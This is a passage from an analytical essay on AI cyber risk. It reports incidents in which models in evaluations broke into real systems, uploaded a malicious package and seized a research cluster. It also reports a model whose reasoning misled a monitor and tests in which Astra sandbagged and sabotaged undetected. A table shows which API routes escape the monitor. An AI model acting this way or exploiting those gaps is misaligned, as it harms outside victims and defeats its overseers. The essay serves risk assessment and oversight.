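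OpenAI's claim is plausible when ordinary customers use the model with every safeguard on. It is much less reassuring about the company's own research, where the break-in happened. Developers have to switch off some safeguards to measure inherent risk, so the tests behind a risk rating can cause harm.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents from a review of 141,006 runs. Anthropic later found a fourth among transcripts that the first search had missed. In each case, the cyber safeguards were off and a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, although Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

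- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 after failing to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
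- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.

In July, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had treated the internet as part of the exercise. In its later assessment, Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned, because the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and took reckless actions to finish their tasks. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behavior barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

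Sealing off test environments would not solve the whole problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

Anthropic also replayed its incidents against newer safeguards. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents, and the safeguard that reviews autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two of them. A monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified everything as simulated based on that reasoning. Publishing this failure makes Anthropic's other results more credible. But Fable 5's classifiers do not protect every Claude model. In Anthropic's adaptive jailbreak test, the attacker completed 73% of its tasks with Opus 4.7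 despite that model's default safeguards.

In a simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But vetted security teams may give a model that kind of task with fewer safeguards, so for them the risks of trusted access and unauthorized action overlap.

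There have probably been more incidents than the known ones. When Anthropic published its first account, it had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Meta has admitted something similar about its own AI.

### Where the monitor can't stop the model

How much OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions can do depends on how the customer connects to Astra. The last three rows of the table cover programming interfaces, which let a customer's own software use the model.

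| Connection | Does the monitor check it? | Can the monitor stop the task? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | Yes | Yes, though the user may be able to review the action and resume |
| Responses interface, with linked requests | Yes | Yes, and the user cannot resume |
| Responses interface, with separate requests | Yes, but it can't connect them into one task | No automatic pause, though it can alert the customer |
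| Chat Completions interface | No | No |

Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time through Chat Completions, which makes a long autonomous attack there less likely, but a customer's software could still run commands that the model writes. If an attack is spread across separate requests, each step might look harmless and the monitor might miss the attack as a whole. The monitor can send an alert, but someone at the customer's company has to notice it and act.

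Even a monitor that covers every route may act too late, though this is less of a problem in a long attack. The agents at Hugging Face took almost 13 hours to get from running code in one place to controlling several clusters of machines, whereas a single command that deletes a database would leave no time to intervene.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its internal monitoring system flagging a concern. It expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem in another 30 minutes. Mythos 5's package reached 15 systems in about the same time. But the model had worked for hours before uploading the package, so a good monitor would have had earlier chances to catch it. OpenAI estimates that its current internal monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

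Astra is also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. These were adversarial tests, and Astra generally respects restrictions better than its predecessor. But Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor even though nobody had told the model to deceive it.

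### Stolen weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. A thief would avoid the developer's classifiers, monitoring and account bans, and could retrain the model to refuse less. The developer could fix a jailbreak in its own product but could not recall a stolen copy. Running a model as large as Astra takes expensive hardware, so well-funded groups are the most likely thieves.

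OpenAI has encrypted Astra's checkpoints, the saved copies of its weights, and restricted access to them. It also limits outgoing network traffic, watches for attempts to copy weights and runs a programme to detect insider threats. These are sensible controls, but the system card's section on them gives no test results that would let a reader estimate the chance of theft.

OpenAI's technical report gives some reason for concern. On 19 July, agents running another internal model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to Artifactory. They then took control of a research cluster in OpenAI's cloud and obtained access tokens for the service that stores its secrets. The model was from the same family as Astra but had different later training. Control of a research cluster is not the same as access to Astra's weights, and OpenAI has since rebuilt the affected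 systems and strengthened its controls. Still, the agents got that far without OpenAI intending any attack on its own systems, whereas a skilled thief would be trying to reach the weights from the start.

### Models from other developers

An attacker who can't use Astra may find another model that is good enough. If that model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights, so the attacker doesn't need to steal them. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but it can't monitor private copies, ban their users or withdraw the model.

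In Anthropic's tests of the Amazon technique, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. Closed models can also be an easy alternative, since FAR.AI's testers jailbroke two of them for under $300 each. Neither result shows that these models match Astra. The flaws in the Amazon report were easy to find, and even GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the Zero Energy network.

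OpenAI expects attackers to gain comparable abilities. In its technical report, it advises companies to treat attacks by groups of cooperating agents as "a credible near-term threat" and predicts that such attacks will be more sophisticated than the one on Hugging Face. Even perfect safeguards on Astra would not prevent an attack that uses someone else's model.

### Added risk and total risk

A developer that says its model poses little risk might mean that the model adds little to existing danger, or that the total danger is low. When several models offer attackers the same help, each can add little even though the total danger is high.

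Suppose AI-assisted attacks would cost $10 billion a year with the models already available. Two developers each have a new model that would let attackers cause another $4 billion of harm. Having both models would give attackers no further advantage.

| New models released | Total yearly loss |
|---|---|
| Neither | $10 billion |
| Either one | $14 billion |
| Both | $14 billion |

Once both models are out, each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would not reduce the losses, even though the two releases together have added $4 billion to them. OpenAI's clause on rival releases raises this problem.

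Safeguards can also work without lowering the total. If the first developer's safeguards prevent three-quarters of the additional harm, the total is $11 billion while only its model is available. It rises to $14 billion when the second developer releases its model with no safeguards. The first developer's safeguards are as good as before, but attackers no longer have to get past them.

As open-weight models improve, attackers have less to gain by stealing Astra's weights or taking over a trusted account, so those routes add less risk. The risk of Astra acting without permission doesn't fall in the same way. If Astra breaks into a company while doing a customer's work, the harm is the same whether or not an equally capable model is available, because no attacker was choosing between the two.

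Added risk is the right measure for deciding whether to release or restrict a particular model. But a cyber insurer has to cover the total risk, because a hospital's claim costs the same whichever model the attacker used.

Trusted access could add to total harm through misuse and reduce it by helping maintainers repair flaws. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, which attackers could use to gain extra privileges. Repairing them before criminals find them could prevent more harm than misuse of the programme causes. To estimate that benefit, a reader would need to know how many of the flaws attackers would otherwise have found, and how quickly organisations install the repairs.

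## Calculate the risk that remains

To work out how much risk remains after safeguards, we first need an estimate of how much the AI model would add without them. For AI-assisted attacks, it helps to split the insurer's frequency into three parts, because an AI model could raise each one separately:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

An analyst estimates the four factors without the AI model and then with it, and the added risk is the difference between the two resulting losses. Modest changes can have a large effect because the factors are multiplied together. If a model increased each factor by 50%, the loss would be about five times as large (1.5⁴ = 5.06).

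The chance that an attack succeeds is also a product. An attacker has to get into a network, run code there, gain privileges and so on, and a failure at any necessary stage ends the attack. If there are nine stages and each succeeds 74% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 6.7% of the time. Raising every stage to 80% doubles that to 13.4%, while raising only one stage to 100% increases it to 9%. So a model that helps a little at every stage can be more dangerous than one that helps a lot at only one.

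### Nine kinds of attack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this method to nine kinds of attack. They assumed that attackers have full use of an AI model's abilities, so their results estimate inherent risk. The last column of the table shows how the expected loss changes when attackers use the best AI models of late 2025, compared with when they get no real help from AI.

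| Attackers | Attack | Effect of late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur criminal | Phishing a small organisation and redirecting its invoices | Rise (the largest) |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing data with bought passwords, then extortion | Rise |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Phishing for logins to sell to other criminals | Rise |
| Crime group of about ten with up to $1 million | Flooding a financial firm's systems with traffic | Rise |
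| Crime group of about ten with up to $1 million | Ransomware against a small company | Rise |
| Crime group of about ten with up to $1 million | Ransomware against a large company | Fall |
| Leading state-level team | Cutting power at a regional utility | Rise |
| Leading state-level team | Cutting power at a major utility | Rise |
| Top unit of a leading state | Stealing weapons designs from a defence contractor | Fall |

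Their starting figures for small-company ransomware show how the calculation works. They assumed 10 criminal groups, each making 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% chance of success. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and $165,000 in ransom. (The ransom figure is an average that allows for the 70% of victims who don't pay.) Rounding the loss to $0.8 million gives:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

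The researchers could check the ransom part of this estimate, which makes up only a fifth of the loss. Their figures imply that each group collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. Scaled up to the roughly 3,000 people they think work in such groups, that comes to $600 million. The analysis company Chainalysis counted $813 million in ransom payments worldwide for 2024, so the agreement is decent for a rough estimate.

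To measure Astra's uplift, an analyst would need to run the calculation once with the AI tools attackers already have and again with Astra, instead of using no AI as the baseline.

### From test scores to losses

Murray and colleagues linked AI ability to these factors through Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, and BountyBench, a benchmark of real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty, then asked experts how likely an attacker would be to complete a given stage with an AI model that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty.

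For ransomware against small companies, nine cybersecurity experts each gave 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, discussed them with the others and then revised them. SaferAI, which led the work, reports in its post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* that this one exercise cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight attacks, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts and had a human expert look for implausible answers.

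The link between scores and losses is weak in places. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can negotiate a ransom, so the team used Cybench, partly because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well the criminals could encrypt a victim's files. Many of the experts found it hard to relate such tasks to negotiation. One expert gave the same answer for every level of difficulty on one factor, and another gave an estimate that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI.

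The simulated experts are a bigger concern. Human and simulated experts both estimated small-company ransomware, and their probabilities were close. But the simulated experts' figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The other eight results depend entirely on simulated experts, so they could be far too low.

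This also makes the two decreases in the table hard to believe. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder highly skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, leaving out some of the very large losses, which lowers the average whether or not AI helps attackers.

### How wide the ranges are

To combine the estimates, the team drew 100,000 random sets of values from the experts' ranges and calculated the loss for each. The table shows the simulated experts' results for small-company ransomware with late-2025 AI. 90% of the draws fell between the low and high values.

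| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 3.7 | 58 | 16 |
| Attacks per group each year | 71 | 588 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 0.44% | 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per attack | $279,000 | $1.84 million | 7 |
| Total yearly loss | $8.8 million | $1.75 billion | 199 |

The most likely total is about $103 million, almost the same as the $102 million for attackers without AI. The two figures are calculated differently, so their similarity doesn't show that AI adds nothing. The $102 million comes from multiplying best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution in which rare, very large losses pull up the average. For an AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks, the most likely total rises to $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion.

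Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and think the results are more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. They assume that defences stay the same, though companies will respond to new attacks, and they acknowledge that their method handles rare catastrophes poorly. SaferAI adds that nobody has yet checked the results against real incidents.

The "late-2025" level is also out of date. It corresponds to solving 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that by February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time of cyber capabilities from eight months to 4.7. At that rate, capabilities would have doubled about three times by December 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 improved even faster. The results for a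 model that solves every task are probably the better guide now.

Some dangers don't fit the method. Its stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Anthropic matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to that catalogue, but found that it has no entry for an AI system that directs a whole attack by itself. The nine risk models also cover only misuse by people, so they provide no estimate for a case like the Hugging Face break-in.

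### The risk of a computer worm

Severe harm is more likely to come from a worm like NotPetya than from thousands of separate ransomware attacks. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates the risk from worms that spread by themselves and destroy or lock up data. It argues that the main obstacle to building one is obtaining an "elite exploit" that works against widely used software, needs no action by the victim and gives the attacker extensive control. The US National Security Agency developed the exploits behind NotPetya and the WannaCry worm, and criminals and states used them within two months of a leak.

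Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters to imagine that an open-weight AI model without safeguards let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such an exploit in three months of full-time work. The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41%, about 3.5 times the figure without this advance. The median forecaster said 15%, a threefold increase. A separate calculation, based on how many attackers would be able and willing to release a worm, put the added damage at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

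These estimates come from only 17 to 21 people per survey round, and most of the ranges again cover a factor of ten to a hundred. The survey took place before Anthropic announced Mythos. But unlike Murray and colleagues, Halstead and Righetti asked what safeguards would do. The median respondent in both groups thought keeping the model proprietary, with refusals and protection against jailbreaks, would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. They generally expected safeguards to stop less skilled attackers but thought sophisticated ones could get past them.

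### What the safeguards leave

Murray and colleagues suggest that the calculation could account for safeguards with one more factor, the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI model. They left it out because determined attackers could already get past most safeguards. A single factor would also be misleading for a model like Astra, because some routes to harm avoid the public safeguards. It is better to calculate the risk from each route separately.

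The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model without safeguards would add 100 units of risk in a year, measured as expected loss. Of these, 80 would come through general access, meaning ordinary customer accounts. The other 20 would come through trusted accounts, stolen weights and the model's own unauthorised actions. The safeguards prevent 95% of the harm through general access and do nothing about the rest:

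- general access: 80 × 0.05 = 4
- other routes: 20
- total: 24

This assumes the safeguards work all year. Now add a 10% chance that someone finds a universal jailbreak that makes them useless for the whole period. The expected risk is:

0.90 × 24 + 0.10 × 100 = 31.6

The remaining risk is either 24, if nobody finds the jailbreak, or 100, if somebody does. The 31.6 is a weighted average of the two. If the chance of somebody finding it stays at 10% a year, there is a 41% chance that the risk will be 100 in at least one of the next five years. Someone worried about severe harm needs to see the 100 as well as the average.

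### How far the rating can fall

Whether a 68% reduction is enough to lower a rating depends on how far apart the levels are. If each level stands for a tenfold difference in risk, a full step down from 100 requires a remainder of 10 or less. The safeguards in the example leave 32, and even perfect safeguards on general access would leave the 20 units from other routes.

Levels can be closer together. On Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks, for instance, each level is "several times" more serious than the last. The table shows the example with three possible spacings.

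| Each level is | Remainder needed for one step down | Example safeguards (31.6) | Perfect safeguards on general access (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times the one below | 33.3 | Just enough | Enough |
| 5 times the one below | 20 | Not enough | Just enough |
| 10 times the one below | 10 | Not enough | Not enough |

The same safeguards can therefore justify a downgrade on one scale but not on another. To judge a downgrade, readers need the developer to say how far apart its risk levels are.

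Fixed boundaries between risk levels can also make a change in label misleading. Suppose "high" runs from 100 to 1,000. A 5% reduction takes a model that starts at 105 out of "high", while an 85% reduction leaves a model that starts at 950 still in it. Readers should look at the size of the reduction as well as the change in label.

The starting level is very uncertain. The range for ransomware is 199-fold, or more than two tenfold levels, whereas the example safeguards lower the risk by only half a level, to about 32% of where it started. But we can estimate the proportion that remains without knowing the total. If the same proportion of the worm estimate of $1 billion to $10 billion a year remained, the loss would be between $316 million and $3.2 billion a year. A developer might reasonably accept the smaller loss and refuse the larger one, even though the safeguards would have removed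 the same share in either case.

### Which inputs matter most

With G for the risk through general access, O for other routes, e for the share of harm the safeguards prevent and j for the chance that they fail completely, the calculation is:

remaining risk = G × [(1 − j) × (1 − e) + j] + O

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the total without safeguards at 100.

| Input | Example value | Better case | Remaining risk | Worse case | Remaining risk |
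|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented through general access | 95% | 99% | 28.7 | 80% | 42.4 |
| Chance of a universal jailbreak | 10% | 1% | 24.8 | 50% | 62.0 |
| Risk through other routes | 20 | 5 | 18.8 | 50 | 57.3 |

Developers publish most about the first input, but here it has the least effect. Raising prevention from 95% to 99% cuts what gets through on an ordinary day by four-fifths, yet lowers the remaining risk only from 31.6 to 28.7. Reducing the chance of complete failure, or the risk through other routes, would help more than further work on the same classifier.

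None of these improvements alone would reduce the risk tenfold, but a combination could. If the developer cut the chance of a universal jailbreak to 1% and prevented three-quarters of the harm through other routes, the remaining risk would be 9.8.

Fast repairs also reduce the expected risk. If the developer closes a universal jailbreak after a tenth of the year, the bad case is 31.6 instead of 100, and the expected risk is 24.8, the same as if the jailbreak had been ten times less likely. This assumes that harm builds up evenly through the year. A repair after five weeks would do little to stop an attacker who needs only a day to build a worm.

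The 95% itself is easy to overestimate, because red-teamers usually count the attempts that safeguards stop, while the calculation depends on the share of harm they prevent. Suppose amateurs make 95% of the attempts but would cause only 20 of the 80 units of harm, and skilled attackers would cause the other 60. If the safeguards stop 99% of amateur attempts and 60% of skilled ones, they stop 97% of all attempts but only 70% of the harm. The remaining risk, even without a universal jailbreak, is 44.2. Entering 97% in the formula would give 22.4, about half the correct figure. The respondents in Halstead and Righetti's survey expected safeguards to work better against amateurs than against skilled attackers.

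The risk figure also depends on the period it covers. Halstead and Righetti think better AI tools for finding and exploiting software flaws would increase the risk from worms for the first few months, because defenders take time to install patches. After that, the tools could raise or lower the risk, partly because software makers can use them to find flaws before release. A developer could get a lower figure by averaging over several years, but this would hide the danger in the first few months.

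### Numbers against words

Nobody knows the true values of the inputs. The figure of 31.6 comes from multiplying and adding three guesses, though it looks like a measurement. One remedy is to give a range. The calculation gives 6.9 with the better value for every input and 80 with the worse values, so "between 7 and 80, probably around 30" is a fairer summary. Readers can still see from it that only the most favourable assumptions would justify a tenfold step down.

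In 2026, a commenter on SaferAI's post argued that multiplying fixed factors leaves out how people react to attacks. If a type of attack becomes very profitable, criminals will carry out more of them. If losses get bad enough, companies will improve their defences and governments may intervene. Any of these reactions could matter more than all the carefully estimated details. The commenter thought it would be more accurate to describe the AI model to experts and ask them to estimate the total damage. He argued that experts who agree on each narrow question can still disagree about the total, and that the choice of formula then hides their disagreement.

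SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people asked for a total may each be imagining quite different events. They conceded that their fixed assumptions are probably the method's biggest drawback. They were also not sure that the gain from narrow questions remains when they combine the answers, and would like to compare the two approaches.

Halstead and Righetti's survey suggests that asking directly does not reliably solve the problem. Respondents' estimates of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage were roughly in line with history. But when asked for the total damage from all such worms in 2026 without better AI, the median expert estimated $15 billion and the median forecaster $10 billion. Past worms suggest about $1 billion a year, and the researchers found the higher totals implausible. They could recognise the error only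 because respondents had given numbers.

SaferAI's main precedent is nuclear power. In 1975, US regulators published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the regulators partly withdrew their support in 1979. But it had identified seemingly minor faults as a major source of risk, and an accident of that kind happened at Three Mile Island the same year. Regulators later set a numerical limit for reactor core damage of less than once in 10,000 years of operation. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using linked probabilities to help set thresholds for AI too. The comparison with reactors is limited, though, because criminals look for another way in when defenses improve, and reactor parts don't adapt like that.

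These are good reasons to distrust a precise total, but weaker reasons to prefer a rating in words, because whoever assigns the rating has to make the same guesses. Suppose a developer says that its safeguards have moved a model from "high" to "moderate", and that those levels differ tenfold. It has implied that no more than 10 of the original 100 units of risk remain. Suppose its staff also believe that the safeguards prevent 95% of the harm when they work and have a 10% chance of failing completely. Those figures leave 14.5 units even if all the risk comes through general access, so the staff have contradicted themselves. If the rating were expressed only in words, neither they nor their readers would be likely to notice the contradiction.

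## Decide what evidence a lower rating needs

Developers can choose flattering numbers, so readers should decide what evidence they would accept before they look at the results. Stronger claims should require more evidence. A developer needs fairly little to say that its safeguards help, more to say that they cut the risk by a stated amount, and much more to say that the model's rating can drop a level.

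The table gives one possible standard. The requirements build up from left to right, so a claim that the rating may drop has to meet every requirement in each row.

| Evidence | "The safeguards help" | "They cut risk by a stated amount" | "The rating may drop a level" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of the deployed configuration | The same attacks with safeguards on and off | Every route to harm, including trusted accounts and the model's own actions | Attempts at the worst attacks by testers skilled enough to carry them out |
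| Pass marks | None needed | A predicted reduction, written down before testing | A published limit on the remaining risk, and a commitment to hold the model back if it misses |
| Outside testers | Useful but not essential | One team free to publish its methods and results | Several teams, at least one of which has seen the unredacted evidence |
| Misuse after release | None needed | Rates for each type of account | Rates that outside investigators have checked |
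| Repair time | None needed | How long each known failure stayed open | A maximum that the developer has kept to |
| Lapse | The version tested | An end date | An end date, and events that end the rating early |

A developer should get credit only for the risk reduction at the pessimistic end of its range. In the previous section's example, between 7 and 80 of the original 100 units of risk remained. Those figures support a claim that the safeguards remove at least 20% of the risk, but not a claim that they reduce it tenfold.

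Nobody can measure misuse before release, so a lower rating on launch day has to be provisional. The developer could start with a limited group of users, count misuse for a few months and then decide whether to keep the rating.

Developers can release a model that has a high rating, as OpenAI did with Astra, which it rated Critical. So this standard wouldn't by itself prevent the release of useful defensive tools, even if it left them with a high rating for months. A developer can argue that the benefits to defenders justify the remaining risk, but it can't use those benefits as evidence that the risk is low.

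### Pass marks, misuse counts and repairs

Passing a test is much weaker evidence if the developer chooses the pass mark after seeing the scores. Suppose a classifier stops 90% of attacks on average. In a test of 50 attacks, it has an 11% chance of stopping at least 48 (96%) by luck. If the developer runs five such tests and publishes the best result, the published score has a 45% chance of being 96% or higher.

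In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) favour a safeguard from other high-risk industries. The developer pairs a measure of danger with a measure of protection, commits to both in advance, and pauses if the protection falls short. For example, if a cyber model can break into a hardened browser by itself, the developer might require that skilled testers fail to get a working browser exploit from the public version in 500 hours.

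A review of twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria found little of this kind. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A company that matched the best of its peers on each criterion would have scored 54%, so stronger commitments are evidently practical. The scores cover only written commitments, and actual practice could be better or worse.

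Counting misuse is harder than setting a pass mark, because a developer's count includes only the cases it noticed. An independent count can help estimate the rest. Suppose the developer confirms 40 attacks that used its model, investigators working from victims' computers find 20, and 8 attacks are on both lists. The developer caught 8 of the investigators' 20, or 40%, which suggests about 100 attacks in all. This estimate is rough, because investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, and it would be too low if both lists mostly contain clumsy attackers. It is still more useful than the developer's count alone.

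Average repair times can also hide the failures that matter most. If a developer closes nine jailbreaks in a day each but takes 60 days to close a tenth, its median repair time is one day, even though the tenth accounts for 60 of the 69 total days that attackers had to use the jailbreaks. Repair time should be measured from when a jailbreak first worked, rather than from when someone reported it, if the developer's logs go back that far.

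These ratings should run for much less than the 12 months typical of cyber insurance policies. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. A rating should end when a new version replaces the tested one, or when the developer loosens the safeguards or opens the model to more users. It should also end if outsiders find a type of harmful behavior that the developer's tests missed. AISI's September report that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity would have been a good reason to reopen a rating after less than four weeks.

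### From evidence to a safety case

Someone still has to argue that the test results justify a rating. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable, with evidence for each step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

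*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a safety case could work for cyber risk. The developer starts with a broad claim, such as "deploying this model creates no unacceptable cyber risk", and breaks it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to test. Often a test has to substitute for the real thing, such as a hacking exercise for an attack on a power grid. The developer then has to claim separately that the exercise is a fair substitute, so that critics can challenge that claim. The developer also lists *defeaters*, which are reasons why the evidence might not support the claim.

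Their template is for arguing that a model is too weak to cause serious harm even without safeguards. OpenAI can't argue this about Astra because it has rated the model Critical. It would have to argue instead that the safeguards prevent the harm and that the model won't attack anyone on its own initiative. The table outlines part of such a case for one of OpenAI's disaster scenarios, a self-spreading exploit against widely used software.

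| Route | Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts | The developer stops users before they have a working exploit | Long attempts by top testers on the public version | Attackers split the work among many accounts |
| Trusted accounts | An intruder loses access before finishing the exploit | Staged account takeovers | A dishonest employee needs no takeover |
| Stolen weights | Thieves can't copy the model | An outside team's attempts to reach the weights | An unknown flaw in a shared service, like the one in the Hugging Face incident |
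| The model's own actions | The model won't build and release the exploit unasked | Honeypot tests and records of real use | The model recognises the tests |

A safety case doesn't have to show that no risk remains. Any defeaters that the developer can't answer describe part of the residual risk. The developer also has to argue that the total remaining risk from all the routes is acceptable, which is easy to forget when the risk from each looks small. Nobody can test for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so Goemans and colleagues ask for evidence that the developer will watch for them, revise the case and respond.

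They leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable given the benefits. They express the limit in words because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical limit reliably and that a number would suggest more rigour than exists. The 199-fold range for ransomware losses supports this view. But a developer could leave the overall limit in words and still put numbers on narrower claims, such as how long top testers need to find a universal jailbreak.

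Feakins and colleagues, who approach the subject from safety engineering, have the more basic objection that AI researchers mostly propose writing the safety case once a model is ready for release. Engineers start at the design stage and keep revising the case until they retire the system. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision the company has already made.

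By that standard, some of the best evidence for Astra comes from before its release. OpenAI paused work that did not meet its stricter security requirements. It also reports that Astra models had to pass alignment tests and then a period of restricted use before staff could use them widely as coding agents. These steps reduced the risk during development, which jailbreak tests on the finished product would have come too late to do.

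The alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. His worry is fair, because staff whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to find arguments that it is. A developer could reduce the problem by paying a separate team, preferably from outside the company, to write the defeaters (reasons the safety case might be wrong).

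### Astra's public record

Astra's system card includes some parts of a safety case, namely disaster scenarios, safeguards and test results, but it doesn't explain how OpenAI reasoned from the results to its conclusion. The table compares the card's account of the cyber safeguards with the standard for a lower rating.

| Evidence | Status | What the system card contains |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the deployed configuration | Met for jailbreaks, partly met for other routes | Staff and four private firms attacked the model together with its safeguards |
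| Pass marks fixed beforehand | Unpublished | Scores, but no mark that a cyber safeguard had to reach |
| Outside testers free to publish | Unmet | OpenAI's own account of what the four firms found, without their names |
| Misuse after release | Unpublished | A description of how OpenAI reviews suspicious accounts, but no counts |
| Time taken to repair failures | Unpublished | A "rapid-remediation process", but no times |
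| Date or event at which the judgement lapses | Unmet | None |

The evidence is enough to accept that the safeguards help. In the test where refusals rose from 59% to 91.5%, half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise one attacker's style.

The record doesn't support a stated reduction in risk, and OpenAI hasn't claimed one. But OpenAI called the safeguards sufficient, so it must have judged that the remaining risk was below some limit. That judgment requires much the same evidence as a lower rating. The internal Safeguards Report may contain much of the missing evidence, including a threshold for each safeguard, but readers can't rely on it without seeing it.

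OpenAI could fill several of these gaps without helping attackers. It already publishes numerical thresholds for biology. In one test of whether Astra could predict the effects of changes to a protein, OpenAI treated a score of 0.60 as a possible sign of Critical capability, and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI says it found the threshold difficult to set and consulted 14 outside experts. Criminals would learn very little from a similar threshold for cyber safeguards, or from a list of repair times with the technical details removed.

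OpenAI also corrected the card six days after release, adding a warning that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Outside assessors

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work at Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can require some redactions, but Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that it cannot veto what METR publishes.

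Redactions can still remove most of the evidence a reader would want. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid giving other AI developers information that could speed up their work. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, but they know how much they are taking on trust.

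METR has also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both reports are about AI speeding up AI research, so neither tests any cyber safeguards. But an assessor with the same rights could report that a cyber safeguard had missed its pass mark without revealing how to bypass the safeguard.

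OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors. They can publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give their own accounts.

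| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|---|
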